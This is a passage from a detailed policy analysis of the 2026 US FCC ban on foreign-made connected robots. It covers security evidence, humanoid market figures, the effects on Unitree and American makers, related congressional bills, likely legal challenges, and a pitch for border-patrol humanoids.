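Supporters can also argue that inspectors could not keep up, because they would have to examine many models, their servers and each important update. Laflamme needed about three months to find the G1 flaws, and the team that studied the robot's data reports never fully broke the encryption on its configuration files. Hardware is even harder to inspect. Carsifu's *Chinese lidar sensors pose hacking risk to US defence equipment, says report* describes a warning from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that the processors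 in laser sensors could hide malicious code that is difficult to detect.

This is a strong objection to any system that promises to find every hidden backdoor, but a much weaker one to minimum requirements. Checking whether all robots share a password or accept commands from strangers takes far less work than proving that a chip contains nothing harmful. AI is also making inspection easier, as Azdoufal's use of a coding assistant suggests, though attackers benefit from the same tools.

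A security standard would address the ordinary flaws that make up most of the public evidence, and a restriction on companies and software under Chinese control would address government pressure. Combining the two would fit the cybersecurity evidence better than a ban on all foreign hardware.

Another argument for acting now is that waiting for a confirmed attack could make removing the robots much more expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the government for stepping in before foreign robots become as deeply embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment did in telephone networks. FDD (2025), the think tank behind the laser-sensor warning, told the Commerce Department that cheap Chinese industrial robots could make American manufacturers dependent on them and introduce security flaws. This argument supports early restrictions, but it does not help in choosing between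 a rule based on origin and one based on security or control.

### The robots that remain

Robots already in use and approved models still on sale may have the flaws the government cited. A critic quoted by ClearanceJobs (2026) called a block on future imports "a procurement policy dressed up as a security measure" if it comes with no plan for equipment already inside an organization.

The criticism is partly right. Stopping new models limits how far the problem can grow, but the FCC's waiver allows security patches for existing models without requiring companies to issue them. A company that ignores researchers, as Unitree did in 2025, can keep selling an approved model without fixing it, while a redesigned, more secure successor would need an exemption. The ban could therefore keep an older, less secure robot on the market longer than a security standard would.

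The exception for federal purchases leaves another gap, because government buildings are obvious targets for espionage. But other procurement rules may restrict what agencies buy.

For now, owners have to protect themselves by changing how they use the robot. Mayoral-Vilches advises people with Unitree robots to turn off Bluetooth and connect them only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. For the Go1, Makris and Finisterre went further and advised owners to take it off their networks permanently and check their records for signs of a break-in. A university laboratory can probably do that, but a household that bought a robot vacuum to run from a phone would lose some of the features it paid for.

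## Measuring the effect on the robot market

The government's other reason for the ban is that the United States relies on foreign factories for its robots, so a war or a trade dispute could cut off the supply. China is the main concern, and news reports usually put its share of the world's humanoids at about 85%. The published figures are mostly about humanoids and do not measure American dependence on foreign robot dogs, vacuums or warehouse robots, which the ban also covers.

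### Where the market figures come from

The 85% figure comes from the bank Barclays. *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as China's share of humanoid "deployments" in 2025. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026), an earlier Associated Press article, describes it as the share of robots that were Chinese-made. These measures differ because a Chinese-made humanoid in a California laboratory is not deployed in China.

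Shipment counts suggest the figure is about right for Chinese-made robots. In January 2026 the research firm Omdia put global humanoid robot shipments in 2025 at about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Three Chinese companies, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH, accounted for about 80% of that total, and any smaller Chinese makers would add to that share. Tesla and Figure AI, two of the best-known American makers, each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

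Research firms disagree about the size of the market, as the table shows.

| Who counted | Period | World total | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, in January 2026 | 2025 | About 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 |
| Omdia, as cited in July 2026 | 2025 | About 15,000 | Over 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
| IDC | 2025 | About 18,000 | About 5,200 | Second to AgiBot |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | About 19,100 | About 8,400 | About 5,900 |
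| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | About 9,700 | Over 7,000 |

Omdia probably raised its total because it made the January estimate before it had complete figures for the year. Unitree's own count for 2025 was more than 5,500, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), which also reported the IDC figures. By Unitree's count, the largest maker was Unitree, not AgiBot.

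The firms may also define "humanoid" differently. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) discusses a two-armed robot on wheels alongside the walking models, and a stricter definition would exclude wheeled robots.

The two counts for early 2026 differ more on what customers do with the robots. Counterpoint found that entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data made up more than 60% of shipments, and manufacturing only 13%. Smart Analytics Global put "industrial and commercial applications" above 70%, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). A robot rented out to dance at events could count as entertainment in one survey and as commercial in the other. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for judging how much real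 work humanoids do.

### How dependent the United States was

The American economy probably relied very little on Chinese humanoids, and China's share of world production does not measure that reliance. Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms* reports that people in the United States used them almost solely for entertainment and research. RoboStore, the main American distributor of Unitree robots, says it has sold more than 1,500 humanoids and robot dogs in North America in total. If China had stopped deliveries in July 2026, laboratories would have had to delay experiments and event companies would have lost an attraction, but few factories would have been affected.

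The supply-chain argument is therefore mostly about the future. If humanoids become common in warehouses and factories, and most of them come from China, a cutoff in the 2030s could do real damage. This concern is reasonable, but it depends on forecasts. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million shipments in 2030, while several people Chan interviewed doubt that demand will keep up with manufacturing capacity.

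The United States depends heavily on China for parts. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Demaitre that China produces more than 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets and could use this as leverage in a dispute. The ban does little to change this dependence.

### What Chinese makers stood to lose

Unitree's exposure is the easiest to measure because the company was about to sell shares in Shanghai when the FCC acted and had to warn investors. Yicai's *IPO前夕宇树科技提示美国市场风险* (2026), citing the updated prospectus, reports that the United States accounted for 18.39%, 19.54% and then 13.30% of Unitree's revenue over the last three years. All foreign markets together accounted for more than 40% each year. Chan puts 2025 revenue at 1.7 billion yuan, so American sales that year were roughly 226 million yuan, or $33 million.

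This revenue will not disappear at once. The main models that Unitree may keep selling in the United States are the G1, H2 and R1 humanoids and the Go2, B2 and A2 robot dogs, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times. Unitree will lose sales as these models age, or sooner if the FCC withdraws their authorizations.

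Most other Chinese humanoid makers had no US sales to lose because they had not yet entered the market. They were expanding mainly in the Asia-Pacific region, Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis told Demaitre. But some were preparing to enter. eWeek's *China’s Humanoid Robots Are Finally Headed to the US* reported that the founder of LimX Dynamics, a Shenzhen start-up, said after the CES trade show in Las Vegas in January that the company was exploring US partnerships.

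The ban is harder on newcomers like this than on Unitree. A company with no authorized model on 28 July has nothing to keep selling, while Unitree has six models it can keep selling. For the next few years, the ban may even protect Unitree from its Chinese rivals in the American market.

### The price gap

Chinese robots are on average at least 20% cheaper than foreign ones, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chan cites. Chan attributes part of the gap to locally made parts. Prices vary widely. Some humanoids sell in China for less than $6,000, while a basic model from EngineAI costs about $26,600 and the Matrix-3, a 5.6-foot robot with dexterous hands, costs about $99,000.

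Some Chinese humanoids are expensive. UBTECH earned 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). That is about $109,000 each, more than four times the average of roughly $24,000 that IDC's figures imply for the whole market. A useful comparison of Chinese and American prices would need to match robots of similar size and ability.

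The gap matters most to researchers, who mainly buy small, cheap machines they can program themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation says American researchers and start-ups "overwhelmingly rely" on Unitree because no other company sells a humanoid with an open development platform. If so, a laboratory that can't buy the next Unitree robot may not find an American equivalent at any price. Even large American companies have built on Unitree's hardware. In June 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a reference design for humanoid developers that uses a Unitree body.

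### RoboStore's factory on Long Island

RoboStore announced the most concrete change of plan after the ban, launching a sister company, Robo Inc., on 10 August to build robots in a 66,000-square-foot plant on Long Island, New York. The Robot Report's *RoboStore launches Robo Inc. to help U.S. organizations deploy robots* (2026) says the company expects the plant to be fully operational by the first quarter of 2027. RoboStore will keep selling its current stock and repairing the robots its customers own, including those at Harvard, MIT, Amazon and Nvidia.

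Robo Inc. had already been working on the plant in secret for a year when the ban came, so the ban did not start the project. It may have changed the project's design or led the company to announce it sooner.

It is also unclear whether Robo Inc.'s robots will count as American. The company intends to combine "global supply chains" with American engineering, software and assembly, and says it will choose hardware to suit each job. If it assembles robots mainly from Unitree parts, they will fail the domestic-content test and need an exemption. The Robot Report suggests that other foreign companies might set up similar American offshoots to keep access to the market. Whether that reduces American dependence on China depends on how many Chinese parts the new factories replace.

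### Unitree's results since the ban

Unitree's shares began trading on 19 August, three weeks after the ban. Retail investors had oversubscribed the offering more than 8,000 times, according to China Daily's *Unitree raises hopes of mega market debut* (2026). Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) reports that the shares sold for 150.80 yuan in the offering, reached 1,100 yuan on the first day, fell to about 404 yuan in mid-October and stood at 666 yuan on 29 October. Investors clearly did not think the ban would ruin the company, but the price varied too much to show what they thought the American market was worth.

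In the third quarter, most of which came after the ban, Unitree's revenue rose 70% from a year earlier to 665 million yuan. Its profit fell 17%. Research and development spending rose 250%, which the company attributed mainly to AI models, computing and new products.

The comparison with the previous quarter looks worse. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026), a Chinese analysis, calculates that Unitree's revenue fell 8.8% from the second quarter and its profit fell by almost half. These declines are not clear evidence of an effect of the ban, because Z Finance attributes the pressure on profit to a lower gross margin and higher spending on research and sales. It also describes much tougher competition from AgiBot, whose first-half revenue was close to 2 billion yuan, compared with Unitree's 1.15 billion.

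Neither account reports American sales separately. American customers provided less than a seventh of Unitree's revenue in 2025, so growth elsewhere could easily have offset the loss of all of them. The ban could also have temporarily raised American sales if laboratories bought extra G1s in case the FCC later restricted that model.

### American makers, laboratories and households

American robot makers had lobbied for months for action against cheap Chinese humanoids. Evan Beard, chief executive of Standard Bots and one of the most enthusiastic, told Semafor that he took calls from prospective customers late into the night of the announcement. The company raised $200 million to expand its American factories, but that was in June, before the ban. It also makes industrial arms, which the ban doesn't cover when they are fixed in place. The calls suggest that some buyers wanted an American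 supplier, but not that they were replacing robots they could no longer get.

The ban also hurts some American makers. Semafor reports that many use Chinese components or do part of their assembly abroad, so their new models may count as foreign. Moving that production to the United States will probably make their robots more expensive. Andrew Kang, who heads the robot-investment company RoboStrategy, called the limits "almost impossible to solve for in the short term".

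Laboratories have felt little direct effect so far because they can still buy the G1. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a backlash from prominent researchers and investors who feared for work that depends on Unitree humanoids. It considers the fear unfounded because of the import allowance for testing and development. The foundation is too confident, given the doubts about academic research and the proposed cut to 40 units.

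Stieler expects the harm to come later, when the ban could slow American work by cutting researchers and start-ups off from newer low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. An American laboratory might still be using a 2026 robot in 2029 while competitors in Zurich or Seoul use a newer one. Researchers who work mainly in simulation would lose less than those who need robots with better hands or longer battery life.

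The ban may affect makers of household robots sooner, since vacuum brands tend to release new models every year and depend on them to attract buyers. iRobot can keep selling its current Roombas, but any foreign-made successor needs an exemption. Matic's exemption gives it an advantage over Chinese brands such as Roborock and Dreame, though they can still discount their approved models. American shoppers might therefore see lower prices on older vacuums before they see fewer choices.

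### Whether the ban will build an American industry

Two days after the ban, the FCC published *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of endorsements. Boston Dynamics praised the FCC as the first federal agency to adopt an "impactful policy in support of the domestic robotics industry". The Alliance for American Manufacturing said it made no sense to depend on a foreign adversary for such technology, and the Coalition for a Prosperous America expected the measure to create jobs. The FCC included only supporters, so the collection doesn't show how the industry as a whole felt about the ban.

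The Foundation for American Innovation makes the most developed economic case for the ban. It argues that no American company could rationally invest in a cheap, open humanoid while competing against Chinese subsidies, low wages and Shenzhen's dense network of parts suppliers. In its view, keeping new Chinese models out would create demand for an "American Unitree".

The foundation says that most American demand for foreign humanoids comes from researchers, and that researchers can still import new Chinese models, so the listing will have little effect on demand for them. If so, an American equivalent of Unitree would gain few customers from the ban. The foundation partly resolves this problem by supporting the 40-unit limit, which would push more researchers toward American robots but also give them much stronger grounds for their complaints.

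An American newcomer would also have to compete with the existing G1, which Unitree may sell for years, and with companies from allied countries that win exemptions. Investors need to believe that the ban will last. Semafor notes that Washington could use it as a bargaining chip with China, and a company is unlikely to build a factory if the next trade deal might lift the ban.

People on both sides of the debate cite drones as a precedent. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations said in the FCC's collection that the December 2025 drone listing was "a shot in the arm" for American makers and that the robot listing could do the same. Stieler points out that after years of restrictions on Chinese drones, the United States still has no competitive maker of mass-market consumer drones, and that the American company Skydio left the consumer market in 2023. Both can be right, because a company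 can do well selling expensive drones to the military and police without making one that hobbyists can afford. If robots follow the same pattern, American suppliers to government and industry would do well, but the listing would do little to help a graduate student who needs an inexpensive humanoid.

Scriven thinks the ban is more likely to hold back American humanoid makers than to help them. Cheap Chinese robots at trade shows and parties have been introducing Americans to the technology, and having fewer of these robots around could reduce interest in buying any humanoid. This seems a weaker objection than the loss of research platforms, since the approved Chinese models can still perform at events and American makers can hold their own demonstrations.

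Most analysts expect China to lose little. Kangyuxiao Li of the investment research firm Morningstar told the Associated Press that the ban removes an important future market and shields American developers from price competition, but "will not materially slow China's overall humanoid development", citing China's manufacturing base and other export markets. Even Unitree, which had an established American business, earned nearly seven-eighths of its revenue outside the United States. Liu Gang, an economist quoted by the Global Times, agrees and adds that the ban could raise costs for American researchers. The state-run paper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Stieler and Scriven raise similar concerns.

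If Li is right, the ban will do little to reduce China's lead, so it should be judged by its effect on American production.

### Separating the ban's effect from existing trends

Many changes that might look like effects of the ban were already under way in July. World shipments of humanoids had nearly quadrupled in a year, by Counterpoint's count, and AgiBot had overtaken Unitree. The American share of Unitree's revenue had fallen while the company was warning investors about tariffs. American robot makers were raising large sums. The Pentagon had recently added Unitree to its list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military, which could deter some American buyers even without the FCC's ban.

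A simple comparison of 2026 with 2027 would mix all of these together. Comparing Unitree's American sales with its European sales would be more informative. If both slow down, the cause is probably competition or weak demand. If only American sales fall, the ban becomes a more likely explanation, although tariffs and the Pentagon's list would remain possible causes. Chinese customs figures are too broad for this comparison unless they are broken down by both robot type and destination. The published total for the first quarter of 2026, 11.32 billion yuan (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026), covers many kinds of robot and 148 countries.

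One way to estimate the ban's effect on investment is to compare American humanoid and robot-dog companies with American makers of fixed robot arms. The arm makers benefit from the same enthusiasm for AI and the same push to bring factories back to the US, but the ban doesn't protect them. If investment in humanoid and robot-dog companies grows much faster than investment in arm makers after July 2026, the ban is probably part of the reason. If both grow at the same rate, the ban probably didn't contribute to the growth.

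If the G1 becomes more expensive in the United States but not in Europe, the cause might be scarcity from the ban or only a new import duty, so the comparison should use prices before duty. To measure the effect on research, someone could compare how long American and foreign laboratories take to publish work on a new robot.

The best time to measure the ban's effect will be after Unitree releases a successor to the G1 that Americans can't buy. Some customers will then choose an American humanoid, as the ban's supporters hope, while others will settle for the old G1 or buy nothing. Until then, American and German buyers can still order the same machine, so even good sales figures will be of little use for measuring the ban's effect.

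## How the ban could be widened, narrowed or overturned

The FCC's listing doesn't stop federal agencies from buying and using foreign-made robots, so a government laboratory could order a new Chinese humanoid that a private warehouse can't. The Communications Act, which gives the FCC its power over devices that emit radio energy, excludes devices meant for the federal government's own use. Extending the ban to federal agencies would therefore require procurement law.

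Procurement law already restricts some federal purchases of Chinese robots. Trade rules generally stop agencies from making large purchases of goods produced in China. Since 30 June 2026, another law has barred the Pentagon from contracting directly with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, which includes Unitree. From June 2027, that law will also restrict purchases through middlemen. Agencies can still make small purchases, and civilian agencies can still deal with Unitree's distributors. The rules don't require agencies to give up robots they already own.

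### Bills to stop federal purchases

The broadest of the proposed purchasing bans is the U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026*, which the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer introduced on 26 March. Representative Elise Stefanik introduced a House bill of the same name on 2 April. The legislation would forbid executive agencies to procure or operate certain "unmanned ground vehicle systems". According to Cotton's office, these are systems, including humanoids, made by foreign entities of concern. Because the ban covers operation as well as purchase, agencies would have to retire robots they already have. A 2023 law placed much the same restrictions on drones.

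The House defense bill takes a narrower approach. Section 163 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the Armed Services Committee reported it in June, applies only to the Pentagon. It would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or otherwise obtaining a humanoid if a company from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea:

- produced or developed it
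- supplied its firmware, software, AI models, update system or cloud services
- controls remote access to it, its maintenance, its data transmission or its updates

The section restricts only new contracts, although its heading includes "procurement and use", so the Pentagon could keep using the robots it already owns. It could also issue a waiver to buy a Chinese humanoid for security testing or research, if it kept the robot physically isolated and told Congress within 30 days of issuing the waiver.

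The definition of a humanoid in this section requires dexterous arms but not legs, so it would cover a two-armed robot on wheels but not an ordinary robot dog. Representative Biggs of South Carolina sought to restrict robot dogs through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would bar the Pentagon from buying Chinese four-legged robots after one year and from operating them in sensitive settings after two. Another amendment filed with the committee would have added a government-wide ban on buying ground robots of any weight. It is unclear whether the House adopted either one.

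Section 163 treats software and parts in almost the opposite way to the FCC's test. It allows ordinary Chinese motors and other off-the-shelf components that give an adversary no access or control, but not Chinese AI models. This approach fits the hacking evidence better than the FCC's.

### Two proposals called the GUARD Act

News about the "GUARD Act" can refer to either of two measures. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's alert *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) uses the name for the Pentagon purchasing ban, whose full title it gives as the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act. Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, introduced the defense bill that contains the ban.

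The other measure, the House's *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026*, would affect the commercial market. Republicans John Moolenaar and Jay Obernolte and Democrat Jennifer McClellan introduced it on 3 June, eight weeks before the FCC acted. It would give a national security agency one year to decide whether humanoids and robot dogs from "covered foreign entities" pose an unacceptable risk. If no agency decided in time, the FCC would have to add all of them to the Covered List. Congress used the same kind of deadline for Chinese drones.

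Moolenaar's bill is narrower than the current ban in two ways. It covers only robots that move on two or four limbs, which leaves out vacuums, mowers and wheeled humanoids. It also applies only to "countries of concern" and explicitly excludes others, including NATO allies. The bill would normally not affect a German or South Korean humanoid, but the FCC's existing entry would still cover it, because the bill would not repeal that entry.

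In other respects the bill goes further than the FCC did. It covers control software as well as machines, and it applies based on who makes a robot rather than where it is made. For example, the bill would cover a Unitree robot built in Ohio from American parts, which the current ban does not. The bill also treats a company as a covered foreign entity if it has a joint venture or a technology-sharing or licensing agreement with a Chinese company. Read literally, this definition could include an American robot maker that licenses a Chinese design.

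The Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026) adds to the confusion over the names. In it, committee chair Moolenaar announced that the defense bill contained the part of his GUARD Act that requires the Pentagon to start determining whether Chinese robots should be banned nationwide. The purchasing ban in section 163 has no such requirement, so the House-passed bill probably includes provisions from both measures. Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, reported mainly on the military ban.

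| Measure | Who it restricts | Which robots | Which origin | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FCC's current listing | Importers and sellers | Connected ground robots over 4.4 pounds | Every foreign country | In force |
| American Security Robotics Act | Federal agencies | Ground robots, including humanoids | Foreign entities of concern | Sent to committees in March and April 2026 |
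| Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act | The Pentagon | Networked robots with dexterous arms | Companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Passed by the House in the defense bill |
| Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act | Importers and sellers | Robots that walk on two or four limbs, and their software | Companies tied to China or another country of concern | House hearing in July 2026; part of it in the defense bill |

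### The prospects in Congress

None of these bills is known to have become law by early December 2026. The defense bill has the best chance because Congress passes one every year, but this one has had unusual difficulty. The House approved it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Most Democrats voted against it because they objected to the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the bill to a disputed voter identification measure before sending it to the Senate. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) quotes Rogers calling the vote "just a single step in a long process".

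Work on the defense act continued through the autumn. On 6 October the two armed services committees were still receiving lobbying letters, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate spending bill, still cited the act by its Senate bill number. The robot provisions have caused much less dispute than the war, but they depend on the same bill, and negotiators could drop them even if it passes.

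Moolenaar's own bill has at least had a hearing. The Select Committee on China's *House Legislative Hearing Spotlights Moolenaar's Bill Banning Dangerous Robots* quotes him as hoping to keep Chinese robots out of American "homes, factories, and fields". Robbins testified in strong support for the trade group AUVSI. The FCC's listing six days later may have made the bill less urgent, because it did much of what the bill was meant to do.

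All unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Lawmakers might eventually go further than the FCC's listing, which does not cover investment. An earlier Senate bill, the *Humanoid Robotic Opposure for the Blocking of Obtainment from Totalitarians Act* (2025), would also extend national security review to Chinese investments in American companies that design, test or make humanoids.

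### How the executive branch can change the entry

The administration can narrow the ban without Congress. The security agencies whose finding led to a listing can send the FCC a new determination, and the FCC then updates the entry. If they reverse their finding, the 2019 Act requires the FCC to remove the equipment from the list, unless another qualifying determination supports the listing.

The agencies narrowed the drone and inverter entries in different ways. They kept the broad category for drones and added exceptions, such as the one for toys. For inverters, they redefined the category, which took just over three weeks.

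Either method would work for robots. Like toy drones, small household vacuums are owned by many families and few people think of them as a military risk, although the government cited hacked vacuums as evidence for the ban. The Department of War could also act alone, because the determination lets it clear "a class of such devices", wording that doesn't limit a class to one company's products. The Department could presumably clear all vacuums, or all robots made in South Korea, if it were willing to find that they posed no unacceptable risk.

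The wording of the robot entry does not appear to have changed by late October 2026. *Covered List Roundup*, published on 27 October, describes the inverter entry in its narrower August form but still refers simply to foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices". Individual Conditional Approvals have narrowed the robot entry in practice, and FCC staff have explained how they interpret it.

The FCC can also widen the ban by acting against models it has already approved. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021, which required the FCC to stop authorizing listed equipment, barred it from using the rules required by the Act to revoke older approvals, but left it free to adopt other rules to do so. In October 2025 the FCC adopted a procedure for stopping the import and sale of approved models while letting owners keep using them. On 17 July 2026 it proposed using this procedure against certain drones.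 If it did the same for robots, Unitree would have the most to lose, because its American business now depends on six approved models.

Naming Unitree itself on the Covered List would also widen the ban. Under the component rule that took effect on 13 October, the FCC could then refuse other companies' robots that contained Unitree's electronics, such as a joint with a built-in motor controller, if it would have refused the same robot from Unitree. The FCC is already enforcing the rule. *Covered List Roundup* reports that in October the agency barred two products from sale because they contained parts from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary.

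### Whether a communications law reaches robots

The most promising legal argument against the ban is that robots are not communications equipment. The 2019 Act allows the FCC to list only "communications equipment or service", which it defines as anything of that kind "essential to the provision of advanced communications service" (roughly, broadband). A robot dog uses broadband, as a television or refrigerator might, but is not essential to providing it in the way a cell tower or router is.

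The FCC reads the definition much more broadly. Its rules cover any equipment with electronic components that is used in broadband networks, and they define broadband as any connection that reaches 200 kilobits per second in either direction. The definition of an advanced robotic device contains the same figure, probably because the drafters wanted to bring robots within the FCC's rules.

The FCC has a reasonable answer to the objection that robots are not essential to providing broadband. The 2019 Act also relies on an earlier law that restricted Chinese surveillance cameras, which are not essential to broadband either, so Congress seems to have expected the list to include some devices at the edge of a network. However, Congress itself decided to restrict those cameras, and it has never done so for robots.

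That difference mattered in *Hikvision USA v. FCC* (2024), in which two Chinese camera makers argued that their products were not communications equipment. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them on this point because Congress had approved the existing list when it passed the Secure Equipment Act in 2021. Robots were added to the list nearly five years later, so the FCC can't rely on the same approval. After *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, also decided in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

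Moolenaar's bill would help the FCC because a court would hesitate to conclude that Congress had passed a law about robots that didn't apply to any. It would help more if it stated that robots are "communications equipment or services" under the 2019 Act. Instead, it covers only robots that fit that phrase, whose meaning is disputed.

The footnote that limits categories on the Covered List to equipment with certain functions gives robot makers another, weaker argument. The functions are routing user data, giving visibility into user data, causing a broadband provider's network to be disrupted remotely, and a catch-all for posing any other unacceptable risk. A robot that sends camera footage over a network probably gives visibility into user data. A court might read the catch-all narrowly, because otherwise the more specific functions would have no purpose. This would help the maker of an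 unusual robot that handles no user data, but it would not remove the whole entry.

### Whether every foreign country can pose the same risk

The 2019 Act refers to equipment "produced or provided by any entity" and then to the risk from equipment made by "such entity". This wording most naturally means that the security agencies assess particular producers. The July determination instead covered every robot maker whose products fail a domestic-content test, including some American ones.

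The FCC may have strengthened this objection in its notice. It explained that robot makers don't face the extra restrictions on named companies such as Huawei because the new equipment "is identified by place of production, not by entity". A challenger could quote those words as an admission that the Act's required finding is missing. The government could answer that "any entity" includes all foreign producers at once and that the Act doesn't limit how many a determination may cover.

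A separate problem is that the hacking incidents all involved Chinese products, so they are weaker evidence for banning robots from other countries. The supply-chain finding is easier to apply to all foreign countries, because a distant war or a shipping crisis could interrupt deliveries from an ally too. It is debatable whether that makes a Swiss inspection robot an "unacceptable risk," but judges are much less likely to overrule the government on that question than on the meaning of a statute.

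### How much a court may review

Courts usually defer to the executive branch's predictions about national security. The appeals court in Washington did so in 2022, when it upheld the FCC's decision to revoke China Telecom's American operating licenses, and again in 2023, when it upheld similar decisions against Pacific Networks and ComNet. In those cases the FCC had weighed the evidence itself. For the robot ban, the FCC maintains that the law required it to accept another body's finding, which would leave a court little FCC reasoning to review. A company would then have to challenge the finding itself, and the government might argue that the body that made it, which the White House convened, is not an agency that can be sued in the ordinary way.

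Courts do not always defer to the government. In the Hikvision case, the same court rejected the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" as too broad but upheld the rest of the restrictions. In 2021 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon from treating the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a military company because the evidence was weak. A challenge arguing that the 2019 Act doesn't cover robots would have a better chance than one arguing that Unitree isn't dangerous, because interpreting statutes is the courts' job.

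A company might also argue that the government must show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted this argument from a Chinese-owned company that had been ordered to give up wind farms it had already bought. A robot maker without an FCC authorization has no comparable property to lose, so the argument would be stronger if the FCC stopped sales of robots it had already approved.

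An FCC bureau issued the robot listing, so a challenger would normally have to ask the full Commission to review it before going to court. The usual 30-day period for requesting a review ended in August. A company that later applies for an authorization and is refused might still be able to challenge the listing when it contests the refusal.

In February 2026, DJI asked the federal appeals court in San Francisco to overturn the drone listing, which was still in force in late October. No court is known to have ruled on the robot listing. A ruling that connecting to a network does not by itself make a device communications equipment would help robot makers as well as DJI. But Congress has singled out DJI's drones in legislation, so the government has an argument against DJI that it lacks against robot makers.

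### Beijing's response and the September summit

Beijing has called the ban protectionist. The charge has some basis because the exemption process puts so much weight on American factories, but a measure can protect both national security and domestic companies.

A complaint to the World Trade Organization would probably achieve little. The United States would invoke the exception for essential security interests, and it maintains that each country may judge for itself whether that exception applies. WTO panels rejected that position in 2022 in disputes over American steel tariffs, but their rulings never became binding because the United States appealed to a body that has had too few members to hear cases since 2019.

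China could do more damage by restricting exports of magnets and other robot parts. In April 2025 it answered new American tariffs with controls on rare-earth exports. A similar response to the robot ban would hurt the American makers the ban is supposed to help. It would also support Washington's argument that relying on Chinese suppliers is dangerous, which gives Beijing a reason to be careful. There is no clear evidence that China has retaliated specifically over robots.

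Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet in September 2026, and easing the ban was an obvious concession for Washington to offer in a trade. The two governments had made such exchanges before. After the leaders met in October 2025, Washington put a one-year hold on a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended some of its newest rare-earth controls. The FCC was still enforcing the robot ban in late October 2026.

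A later deal could still end the ban, since the agencies that made the finding can reverse it. Moolenaar's bill would make that harder for Chinese humanoids and robot dogs. An agency that cleared them would have to report to Congress within 30 days. Every other qualifying national security agency would have to review the decision within 180 days and report its own conclusion.

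## Judging the proposal to patrol the border with humanoid robots

On 16 August 2026, nineteen days after the ban, Fox News reported that Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, had proposed using humanoid robots to patrol the US border with Mexico. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the company had demonstrated its technology to officials of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees the Border Patrol. He said the company's Phantom robot can cross uneven ground on its own, map its surroundings and distinguish people from other obstacles.

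The Fox article *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (Picasso, 2026) quotes a DHS spokesperson as saying that the department had no "non-contractual agreements, pilots, or active prime contracts" with Foundation. This neither confirms nor denies the demonstration. Companies often show products to agencies that never buy them, so the demonstration could have taken place even if the spokesperson's statement is true. The article does not describe where it took place, what the robot did or how often it failed.

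Foundation co-founder Michael LeBlanc had earlier told Time that the company was in "very close contact" with DHS about border patrols, according to Defense Mirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline*.

### How a sales pitch became a government plan

Two days after the Fox article, the technology site Futurism published *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026), which said the government was looking for companies to fulfill a contract for humanoids. The Fox article it cited reported only that a company was looking for a customer. In November, *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) described the contacts as talks to supply robots and wrongly dated the August interview to April.

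Other outlets made smaller changes. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat ran a headline saying the United States was considering the robot for border patrol. The OECD's *AI Humanoid Robots Proposed for U.S.-Mexico Border Security* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, presents the demonstration as fact, though only Foundation has vouched for it. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* (2026) was more careful, noting that the proposal was not yet a government program.

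### What is known about Phantom

Foundation has built two versions of Phantom. The MK-1 was the current model when Pathak spoke to Fox, and the company launched the MK2 in November 2026. Most of the figures below come from Foundation itself.

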